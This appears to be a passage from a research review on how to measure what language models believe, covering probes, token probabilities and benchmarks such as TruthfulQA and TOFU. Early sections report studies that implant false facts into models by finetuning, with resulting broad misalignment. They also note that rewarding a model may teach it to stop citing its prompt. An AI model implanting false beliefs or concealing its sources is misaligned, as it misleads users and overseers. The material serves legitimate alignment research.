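Villegas-Suarez and colleagues were mainly interested in a side effect of the training. Earlier research had found that finetuning a model on harmful material in one area, such as bad medical advice, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Harmless wrong answers had a similar effect. When the wrong answers were in arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, as measured by its multiple-choice probabilities, the more misaligned it became after training.

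A second experiment concerned single facts, such as the outcome of the Brexit referendum, and came closer to implanting a particular belief. The researchers chose 12 facts that the original model already represented as true, and trained it to assert the opposite. They used a probe to measure how much belief in the true fact survived:

$$\text{surviving belief}=\frac{\text{mean score of true statements}-\text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated statements}}$$

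A positive value means the probe still scores the true version higher. All the trained models asserted the false version in their answers, but those with more surviving belief were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

The researchers also compared two ways of producing the training answers. In one, they told a model to answer as if the false fact were true and never admit that it was false. In the other, they gave it a coherent account of a world in which the fact was true. They again removed these instructions before training. The coherent account left most of the trained models with a surviving belief below zero, and it led to less misalignment for almost every fact. On this evidence, how training presents a claim affects the model's surviving belief and misalignment, as well as whether it repeats the claim.

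The two experiments, however, found opposite relationships between probe readings and misalignment. In the first, the paper treats the multiple-choice probabilities as showing the surviving true belief, and the most misaligned models were those whose probe readings had moved furthest toward the trained answers. In the second, it treats the probe as showing that belief, and the most misaligned models were those whose readings had moved least. The experiments used different questions and different probe scores, so both results can be correct, but they can't both support a simple rule that misalignment rises when a probe still detects the truth. The finding that some kind of conflict goes with misalignment is more secure than any account of which reading shows the belief.

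### When the signal of falsehood disappears

Synthetic document finetuning requires a new training run for each claim. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an attempt to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its system prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about in the tags, and tested the model on claims it had not seen.

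A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the model met this standard 9% of the time before the training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. After similar training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but it usually cited the prompt, so at most 20% of its responses counted as showing belief.

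Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they make more likely in the output. Among the ten highest-ranked words, they counted those such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model finished reading the claim in the tags.

| Model | Claim in the tags | Falsity words in the top ten |
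|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained on many facts in tags | True | 0.010 |
| Trained on many facts in tags | False | 0.013 |

The signal that marked false claims in the original model had almost disappeared in the model trained with tags. On its own, this suggests that the model accepted the claims.

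Its behavior under pressure was less convincing. The researchers asked about a claim, told the model that reliable sources contradicted the claim, and then insisted that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model asserted the claim at the start and still held it at the end in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The size of the falsity signal did not predict which claims the model would hold (correlation 0.03).

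A model that abandons the claim under pressure may have believed it until then. Slocum and colleagues found that convincing evidence in a conversation could also move a model without this training from a true belief to a false one. Still, if the missing signal meant that the model firmly accepted these claims, we would expect it to defend them more often than it did.

Sutradhar and Roger point out that training may have changed the activations so that the lens, which they had fitted to the original model, no longer detected a judgment of falsehood that was still there. To check this, they fitted a new lens to each trained model. The result hardly changed, with true and false claims in the tags differing by at most 0.004.

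This makes a simple mismatch between lens and model less likely, but another result suggests that the training had a broader effect. For plainly false statements placed in the system prompt without tags, the signal was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Inside the tags, it fell from 1.46 to almost zero. The models may have learned not to assess the truth of text in that position, which is different from judging it to be true.

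The researchers also trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt. The share of conversations in which it maintained the claim to the end rose to 55%. They warn that this training may have taught the model to stop citing the prompt without making it believe the claim more. A better score on a measure is not independent evidence of belief when that measure was part of the training.

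Training can also change a model's answers about things it was never trained on. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various entities were real or fictional, and combined the probabilities of the two answers into one number, as in the yes/no credence formula, with higher values favoring "real". The original model averaged 0.008 for invented entities, such as a mineral called orrenite. Models that had each learned one false claim from synthetic documents averaged 0.343 for the invented entities and 0.963 for real ones. The model trained with tags averaged only 0.116 for the invented entities.

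These models had not been trained on anything about orrenite. Training on confident descriptions of something false apparently made them more likely to accept other invented things. If a model becomes more likely to call an implanted claim true, part of the increase may come from this general effect. Researchers can estimate this effect by asking the model about made-up claims that were not in the training documents.

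## What would a measured quantity have to do to count as a belief?

After training on wrong answers, a model's open-ended answers, its multiple-choice probabilities and a probe can each suggest a different belief. Choosing between them requires standards that don't assume which one is right. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A quantity can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets all four, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

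### Four standards

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would start with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and researchers should likewise start with settled facts. If a model's supposed beliefs were mostly false even there, they couldn't help explain why it performs well. Coherence means that the readings fit together as logic and probability require, and that rewording a claim doesn't change its reading. The method should also work on combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

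Uniformity means that the same measurement method works across subjects. A probe would fail this requirement if its direction represented truth in statements about numbers but falsehood in statements about cities. Use means that the model relies on the represented information to produce its output, as a person relies on a belief to decide what to do.

Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these standards for representations inside a model. Economists get people to reveal their credences by offering bets and payments. It isn't obvious that this would work on a program that can't spend money, but researchers can inspect a model's activations directly. Researchers can also apply the standards to measures based on output.

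| | Sentence log-probability | Yes-no score | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good on many matched pairs, often reversed by "not" | Can be well calibrated, depending on prompt and training | Often better than the output, but unreliable on new kinds of statement |
| Coherence | Coherent about text, which is a different subject | Varies greatly between models | Depends on the layer and the training data |
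| Uniformity | The best correction changes from test to test | One formula, but errors vary with the question | Transfers across many subjects, fails on some kinds of lying |
| Use | Governs the text, with little sign that the total guides other answers | Governs one answer | Interventions have effects, but the results are mixed |

Next-token probabilities determine what the model writes, so they affect its behavior. But the log-probability of a whole sentence is a total that a researcher adds up afterward. The model doesn't ordinarily compute the total for "Paris is in France" and use it when giving advice about trains. The yes-no score is closer to a belief in this respect only if whatever makes "Yes" probable also shapes the model's advice and decisions.

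The direction in a model's activations that tracks truth most uniformly may not be the one the model uses. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others, but the probes did little better than chance when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the data together did well everywhere, so a general direction does exist. Yet shifting the model's activations along a general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while shifting them along directions specific to one subject strengthened it, so the model appeared to use the specific directions instead.

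Use is also the hardest standard to test. A model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive would both perform better with true beliefs, but they would write opposite things. Researchers need to know what else influences the output before they can predict how a belief should affect it.

### When p and not-p don't sum to 1

The yes-no formula makes the scores for "yes" and "no" sum to 1 within a single question. Coherence also requires agreement between two questions, one about a claim p and one about its negation:

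$$cr(p)+cr(\text{not-}p)=1$$

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation a probability of 0.6. Someone who treated these numbers as fair prices would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer spends $1.30, receives $1 and loses $0.30 whether or not the claim is true.

Sentence probabilities don't have to pass this test. In the elevator example, the probabilities of the two sentences summed to less than 0.01. They are still coherent as probabilities of what someone will say, because people usually say neither that the elevator is working nor that it is broken. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would make them pass the test by definition, so passing would show nothing about belief.

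Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured how far models' yes-no scores for a statement and its negation are from being consistent. They used 160 items, each a pair of sentences or a medical research question with background passages, and told the models that exactly one of three labels applied. For each label, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off, and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

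| Reading | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with "no" to both | Pairs with "yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, probability of the first token | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, probability stated in its reply | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |

The largest gap was for the label "entailment", which means that the first sentence implies the second. Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". Its average credence in the label is therefore 0.11 if we use the first probability directly, but 0.58 if we subtract the second from 1. A credence of 0.11 suggests that the model rejects the label, while 0.58 suggests that it leans toward accepting it.

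Difficulty with the word "not" can't be the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues replaced "not X" with "either Y or Z", naming the other two labels, the sums fell even further below 1. The measurement method is also partly at fault, since Qwen's token probabilities erred toward "no" and its stated probabilities erred toward "yes" on the same questions. The result is a good reason to distrust first-token scores from this model, but a weaker reason to conclude that the model has incoherent beliefs. It also doesn't apply to every model. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly 1.

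Probes can fail in the same way. For example, the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues classified both a true statement and its negation as true.

### Does incoherence rule out belief?

People are incoherent too, but we still say they have beliefs. Psychologists have found that when people separately judge the probabilities of three or more possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, their answers tend to sum to more than 1. Jev's probabilities for the three labels also summed to more than 1, averaging 1.14. Qwen's token probabilities summed to 0.71, so its errors can't simply be human errors that it learned to copy.

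*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which compares models' stated beliefs with their decisions, points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent. Requiring exact coherence would rule out nearly every candidate for belief. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe's scores satisfied four probability constraints in at most 0.206% of cases for any model and subject. But the test allowed an error of only one part in a hundred million, so a failure could be a tiny deviation or a serious contradiction.

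The size and pattern of the errors are more informative. If asking a question in ten ways gives credences between 0.75 and 0.85, we can reasonably say that the model's credence is about 0.8 and each reading is a little off. If the answer moves from 0.11 to 0.58 whenever the question contains a negation, there may be no single credence to measure.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applied a harder test to seven recent models. Suppose a model thinks a news source is careful with probability 0.7. It gives the source's latest claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its overall probability for the claim should then be

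$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.4=0.75$$

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Three other models were substantially inconsistent, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors about the true probability, so incoherence can be a useful warning of error even when it doesn't show that the model lacks a belief.

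Coherence of this kind also depends partly on arithmetic. All seven models were nearly coherent on those of Potash's items that gave every probability and worked as plain calculations. They did worse on items that described something only as "usually" happening, or that combined several linked parts in one claim. These items are closer to ordinary belief, because the model has to form its own estimate before it can be consistent about it.

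A credence should also respond properly to evidence. In Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), *From Evidence to Belief*, GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions rose from 0.85 to 0.94 when the prompt included a helpful passage. An irrelevant passage lowered confidence to 0.71, when it should have had no effect. Accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%, so the lower confidence was at least appropriate. GPT-3.5 is now old, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models still fail to update probabilities accurately when they answer without reasoning.

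### Inner causes or successful predictions

On the representational view, a belief is an internal state that represents the world and helps cause behavior. For example, someone takes an umbrella partly because of a brain state that represents rain. A state in a language model could be physically very different and still count as a belief if it played the same role.

On this view, a log-probability is at most evidence of a belief, because it is an effect of whatever goes on inside the model. Nor does carrying information make a quantity a belief. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know which animals passed. A model's probabilities could likewise inform us about Paris without being beliefs about it.

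Keeling and Street think researchers are making claims about inner states of this kind, but consider the evidence that models have such states inconclusive. They set aside what models report about themselves, since training teaches models to imitate people who do have beliefs. A better argument is that credences would explain abilities such as finding a route through a simulated building, but learned patterns in language might explain those abilities too. Success with probes is also inconclusive, because a probe could predict truth from a state other than belief. Keeling and Street give the example of a model whose desires happened to be stronger for true propositions. Even a belief-like state might record only "true" or "false", without any degree of confidence.

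Interpretationists are less concerned with a system's internal workings. They hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict what it does, assuming it is roughly rational. Suppose a model gives "The elevator is broken" a higher probability than "The elevator is working", but tells a visitor with heavy luggage to take the elevator and plans a tenth-floor delivery that relies on it. An interpretationist would say the model believes the elevator works. The log-probabilities are one more fact about its behavior, and here they predict the rest badly. A representationalist would probably reach the same verdict, but would want to find the internal state that produced the advice.

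The two views also call for different experiments. Representationalists need probes and interventions, while interpretationists need many decisions about the same matter to see whether a single credence could explain them all.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran an experiment of the second kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

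Each case came with 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rough likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision. Many of the decisions were equivalent for anyone who follows the odds. For example, in one version a doctor had to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least one in three. In another, the doctor had to decide whether to screen when missing a case was twice as bad as a needless test. A third offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise.

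Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For each yes-or-no decision, they fitted a curve of the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})}=\alpha+\beta\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where β is positive, so a higher z always makes action more likely. With invented values of 2.2 for α and 2 for β, the model acts half the time when z is 0.25, 10% of the time when z is 0.1 and 90% of the time when z is 0.5. It behaves like a slightly unreliable decision maker whose threshold is 0.25.

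To test the idea, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked correctly (chance is 0.5). The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a curve fitted on two domains also predicted decisions in the third.

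In the best models, the stated probability was a good substitute for the full set of answers, recovering over 90% of the predictive performance, measured as concordance above chance. If all the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. In weaker models, it was a worse substitute, and equivalent decisions could have different thresholds. These models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form.

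For an interpretationist, this is strong evidence that capable models have something like credences, at least about cases described in a prompt. A skeptic can reply that a printed risk chart also turns a patient's details into one number and a set of decisions. The chart couldn't be used to answer questions about Werewolf, but the case for credences still depends heavily on accepting prediction as the test. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that someone could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

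The study also provides no direct evidence about token probabilities. The researchers sampled every response as text, usually after the model had written out its reasoning, and never compared the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" or of two sentences. We can't assume the finding applies to token probabilities, because Li and colleagues found that Qwen's token and stated probabilities erred in opposite directions. To test log-probabilities, researchers would have to infer z from them and see how well they predict the same decisions. Sentence log-probabilities would be at a disadvantage because they also depend on wording and on how often people mention something.

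### Whose belief is it?

A base model has learned to continue text by all kinds of writers, who disagree with one another. If the context leaves the writer's identity open, the probability of an answer is an average over possible writers:

$$P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{text})=\sum_{\text{writers}}P(\text{writer}\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{writer, text})$$

Suppose a model is predicting the answer to "Does the Sun orbit the Earth?" in a text. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the writer being modern and 0.2 to the writer being an ancient astronomer. The modern writer would say "Yes" with a probability of 0.01 and the astronomer with a probability of 0.95, so the total for "Yes" is 0.198. The total is near 20% because the model is unsure who is writing, though neither writer is 20% confident and the model needn't be unsure about the Sun. If another line raises the probability of the astronomer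 to 0.99 without giving any evidence about the Sun, the total rises to 0.94.

After post-training, a model usually replies as one character, the helpful assistant, so the yes-no score mostly measures what that assistant would say unless a prompt asks for someone else. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin, and applied truth probes to false claims that those characters would have accepted. The model stayed in role when asked who it was, but the probe scores changed little. The role-play did have some effect, since these claims scored as less clearly false than false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

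Some kinds of training had deeper effects. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training a model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's false claims by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on the character's worldview and descriptions of itself, raised them by 0.12. When challenged, the model defended these claims 14% of the time after the lighter training and 62% after the more thorough training. In models that narrow harmful training had made broadly misaligned, the scores of false claims denying or excusing historical atrocities moved by 0.28.

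These results seem to conflict with the finding that truth probes usually classify false claims as true when a system prompt states them. The difference is most likely due to the prompts. The prompts in that experiment argued that a particular claim was fact, whereas those used by Sturgeon and colleagues described a character and left the model to infer what the character would think. A probe may therefore distinguish playing a part from accepting information, a difference that is easy to miss in next-word probabilities.

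A belief might also be specific to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, so the view came partly from the model's parameters and partly from the conversation.

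*From Prompts to Posteriors* found that probabilities from separate conversations often broke the rules of probability, but stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue. In a dialogue, the model's input includes its earlier answers, so it can make later ones fit. Such coherence is evidence of a stable view in that conversation, but the model may start a new conversation with a different view.

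## Which evaluations rest on these comparisons, and how far can they be trusted?

Researchers need to test the same question with many prompts to separate a model's stable view from an effect of the prompt. Most published evaluations take one measurement per question and report an average. Tests of knowledge, truthfulness, social bias and deliberate forgetting all use log-probability comparisons this way. Their scores can be good evidence that two versions of a model differ, but they are much weaker evidence of what any model believes.

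### Knowledge tests during training

A model partway through training often can't follow instructions, so its developers compare the log-probabilities it gives to a set of answer options instead of asking it questions. Two common benchmarks for this are HellaSwag and ARC. Developers count how often the right option scores highest and treat the result as a measure of common sense (HellaSwag) or knowledge of science (ARC).

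The wording of the options can produce the same result. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice tests for three flaws: questions that appear word for word online, options that give the answer away, and violations of 19 rules for writing exam questions. Every HellaSwag item broke several of the rules. Across the tests, questions that were already online tended to raise accuracy. Writing errors tended to lower it, and they changed the ranking of models more than chance would.

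These flaws matter less when developers compare a model with earlier versions of itself. The questions, the scoring formula and the way the model splits text into tokens stay the same, so a preference for short answers affects both scores. If accuracy on ARC rises from 40% to 60%, the model has learned something that helps with those questions. This is the safest use of such scores, and it requires no claim about belief. But if a test compares the probabilities of answer letters, a jump in accuracy may mean only that the model has learned to reply with a letter. A drop in accuracy can also mislead. For example, the largest Pythia model got worse at the hardest pairs of possible and impossible events during training, while it learned more about what is typical.

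Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, designed a successor to LAMA that works for models that read from left to right as well as for models that fill in blanks. It writes out one statement for each possible answer and ranks the statements by log-probability. Their illustration uses the capital of Uganda:

| "The capital of Uganda is ..." | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| Kampala | −6.2 |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 |
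| Thimphu | −8.4 |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 |

The right statement's log-probability is 0.9 higher than the next one's, which makes it about 2.5 times as probable. LAMA could not include a name like Bandar Seri Begawan because its answers had to be single tokens.

BEAR also removes some easy ways to score well. In LAMA's main set of facts, "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on, so a model could score well by always giving it. In BEAR, the possible answers to each type of question are correct about equally often. Wiland and colleagues also dropped subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" in a question about its manufacturer.

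A model can still succeed just by associating "Kampala" with "Uganda". A high score is good evidence that a model has stored many such associations. To conclude that the model believes Kampala is the capital, a researcher would also need to know how the model uses that association.

### TruthfulQA

Most knowledge tests cover matters on which people usually write the truth. *TruthfulQA* (2021) instead contains 817 questions to which a popular answer is false, on subjects such as health, law and politics. Larger models of the time did worse than smaller ones. The paper suggests that larger models may be better at learning the falsehoods in their training text, or that the questions may exploit some other weakness of large models. If the first explanation is right, a model can score low because it predicts people's answers well, regardless of what information it has about the truth.

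*No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes the test's two multiple-choice scores. In MC1, only one of several options is true, and the model gets the question right if it assigns that option the highest log-probability. In MC2, several answers are true and several are false, and the score is the true answers' share of the total probability. Here is an invented example for the question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?"

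| Answer | True? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing in particular happens" | yes | 0.02 |
| "It has no lasting effect" | yes | 0.01 |
| "You get arthritis" | no | 0.03 |
| "Your fingers swell" | no | 0.01 |

If MC1 uses "Nothing in particular happens" as its true option, the model fails, because "You get arthritis" is more probable. Its MC2 score is 0.03 out of 0.07, or 0.43. Adding another false answer, "You develop arthritis", also with a probability of 0.03, would lower the MC2 score to 0.30, although the model hasn't changed. MC2 therefore depends partly on how many wordings of each answer the test lists.

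A test-taker could also guess some of the answers from the options alone. Alex Turner and his colleague Kurzeja showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. *Truth Neurons* (2025) cites this result as its reason for switching to a version with two options.

Evans, Chua and Lin had introduced that version of their benchmark in response. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), they acknowledged that the original format could inflate scores. The new one pairs one true answer with one false answer, so a model can't find the true answer by picking the option that differs from the others. They compared results on the two formats to see whether models had been using this shortcut. Nearly all models did better with two options, and the researchers took this as a sign that the extra options had not helped. But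 guessing is right half the time with two options and only a quarter of the time with four, so we would expect most models to do better with two even if some had used the shortcut before.

Other cues to the true answer remain when answers are paired. According to *judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA's answers, 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. If negations occurred independently in the two answers of a pair, a program that chose the answer opening with one, and guessed when both or neither did, would be right about 60% of the time. Longer and more hedged answers are also more likely to be true. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA online, so a newer model may have seen the questions with their answers.

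*No One Size Fits All* still uses MC1. A rise in MC1 after a change to a model shows that true options have become more probable relative to false ones. The model may have become more truthful, but it may also have learned to prefer cautious sentences that begin with "No". Researchers can check whether the gain persists on pairs where only the false answer begins with "No".

### Paired sentences and social bias

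CrowS-Pairs, which Nikita Nangia and colleagues published in 2020, applies the same kind of comparison to stereotypes. It has 1,508 pairs of sentences written by crowd workers. The sentences in a pair are meant to differ only in the social group they mention, and one is more stereotyped than the other. The original method scores the words the two sentences share, given the words that differ, so a sentence doesn't score lower just because the name of a group is rare. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher. Researchers treat 50% as unbiased and anything above it as evidence that the model has absorbed stereotypes.

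*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) examined the pairs in CrowS-Pairs and similar tests and found that many contain errors, don't express a clear stereotype, or change something besides the group. If one sentence in a pair is less grammatical or makes less sense, a model can assign a higher probability to the other for that reason. The creators of CrowS-Pairs later warned that because of these problems, it may not be a good indicator of bias.

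Even a well-written pair can mislead, because people leave out what readers already assume. Writers use "male nurse" more than "female nurse" because readers expect a nurse to be a woman. A model that has learned this pattern will assign "nurse" a higher probability after "male" than after "female". The test will then record a preference against the stereotype, even though the pattern exists because writers assume the stereotype.

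The average score also doesn't show how strong a model's preferences are. A model that strongly prefers the stereotyped sentence in half the pairs and the other sentence in the rest scores 50%, and so does a model with almost no preferences. The score may not predict what a model writes, either. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) analyzes this problem for tests of misgendering, which check whether a model uses a person's correct pronouns. Suppose a model gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.55 and a wrong one 0.45. A comparison counts this as a success, but the model would write the wrong pronoun in about 45% of sampled sentences.

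A paired-sentence score can show that a change to a model altered its preferences on a particular set of sentences, but not whether the model is prejudiced. To establish that, researchers would have to test how the model treats people from different groups in actual tasks.

### Has the model forgotten?

Unlearning is training that tries to remove information from a finished model, for example because someone wants their personal data deleted. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on information invented for the purpose, so its source is known. The researchers used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on this material. They then tried to remove the information about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and trained comparison models without any data on those authors.

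Their main measure is the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with the right one:

$$R=\frac{\text{average of }P(\text{wrong answer}\mid q)^{1/n}}{P(\text{reworded right answer}\mid q)^{1/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. The right answer is a paraphrase, because training has made the original wording especially probable. For one invented author, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a wrong answer replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance". Suppose the right answer has an average probability of 0.50 per token and the wrong ones 0.10. The ratio is then 0.2, and the right answer is clearly more probable per token. If these averages become 0.20 and 0.18 after unlearning, the ratio rises to 0.9, and the right answer is only slightly more probable per token than the wrong ones.

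Maini and colleagues then use a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with those of the comparison model. They call the test's p-value forget quality. They interpret a high value as successful forgetting, because it means the test didn't detect a difference between the two models' ratios.

The result depends heavily on the wording of the right answer. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to assign lower probability to its answers about 1% of the material. They report the base-10 logarithm of forget quality, for which 0 is best. With paraphrased answers, the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but in published examples the model still gave the original answers word for word. When Cho and colleagues used the original answers instead, the score was −31.05. A score of −5.03 is still a failure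 by the usual standard, since a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to −1.3, but the score had improved greatly even though the training had made little progress.

Conversely, the original wording can disappear while the fact remains. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model had learned that the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Unlearning lowered the probability of this answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but when asked which language the author used, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." Probabilities sum to 1, so when training makes one wording less likely, others become more likely, often paraphrases. Another method left the model repeating the word "always", and all of its scores fell to zero, which counts as perfect forgetting under that scoring.

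*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such measures on 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, 30 that had learned the information in question and 30 that had not. The truth ratio separated the two groups best. It ranked a model with the information above one without it 95% of the time, compared with 82% for the probability of the answer.

The truth ratio did much worse in a test of whether forgetting lasts. Dorna and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the forgotten material and measured how fast their scores recovered. A measure gets 1 on this test if the unlearned models recover no faster than a model that never had the information. The truth ratio got 0.43. Many models that seemed to have forgotten the material relearned it quickly, which suggests that they still contained some of the information.

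The truth ratio is therefore good at detecting information a model can still express, especially when researchers also score a comparison model. A score that suggests ignorance is weaker evidence that the information is gone. Cho and colleagues propose a broader comparison, in which researchers sample many answers from both models and measure the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. By this measure, many unlearning methods left a model further from the comparison model than it was before unlearning.

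### Answer letters and written answers

Scoring answer letters avoids differences in answer length and wording, but it can introduce two other biases. A model may favor a letter because that token is common in text, or favor an option because of its position in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D. This test can't distinguish the two biases because the letter and position change together. Researchers could separate the biases by relabeling the options without moving them.

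The first token of a reply may also not be an answer at all. A post-trained model might begin with "Sure", or with the "A" of "A possible answer could be C". Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the letter with the highest first-token probability with the option that each model chose in its written reply. These are their results on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions:

| Model | Letter and reply differ | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by reply |
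|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

For the smallest model, the two methods disagreed on more than half the questions, but their accuracy differed by only six points. When they disagreed, sometimes only the first method was right, sometimes only the second, and sometimes both were wrong. Similar average scores therefore don't show that two methods measure the same thing on individual questions.

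The first token was also easy to influence. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a set of opinion questions, with an example of the format that ended in "Answer: C". The first-token method then picked C about 85% of the time, while the written replies were spread more evenly. A researcher who relied on the first token would have mistaken the effect of the example for a strong opinion. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the researchers altered the questions.

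A fixed opening phrase can remove much of the mismatch. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, started each reply for the model with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then compared the letters. They also tried putting an instruction in the prompt. The effect on Gemma 2 9B was dramatic:

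| Test | Ordinary prompt | Added instruction | Opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| HellaSwag | 43.0% | 63.6% | 69.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 38.6% | 81.2% | 96.6% |

On MMLU, the phrase moved Gemma 2 9B from last of eight models to second. Its parameters hadn't changed, so the low score reflected how it began its replies. Qwen 2 7B, which already answered in the expected format, gained only 0.2 points. The added instruction was less reliable. On ARC-Easy, the instruction more than doubled Gemma's accuracy but lowered Qwen's from 94.3% to 74.1%. Cappelletti and colleagues chose their phrase because it had done well in preliminary trials, so another phrase might help less.

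Larger and newer models handle the multiple-choice format better. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the right answer to every MMLU question in the same position, repeated this for all four positions, and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy. They scored written answers, so their results don't show how biased the letter probabilities are.

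| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 points | 56.9 points | 5.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 7.2 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |

The bias had nearly disappeared in models that reason at length before answering. It remained larger in languages other than English, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even when it answered step by step. A test with a small bias in English may therefore have a larger one in translation.

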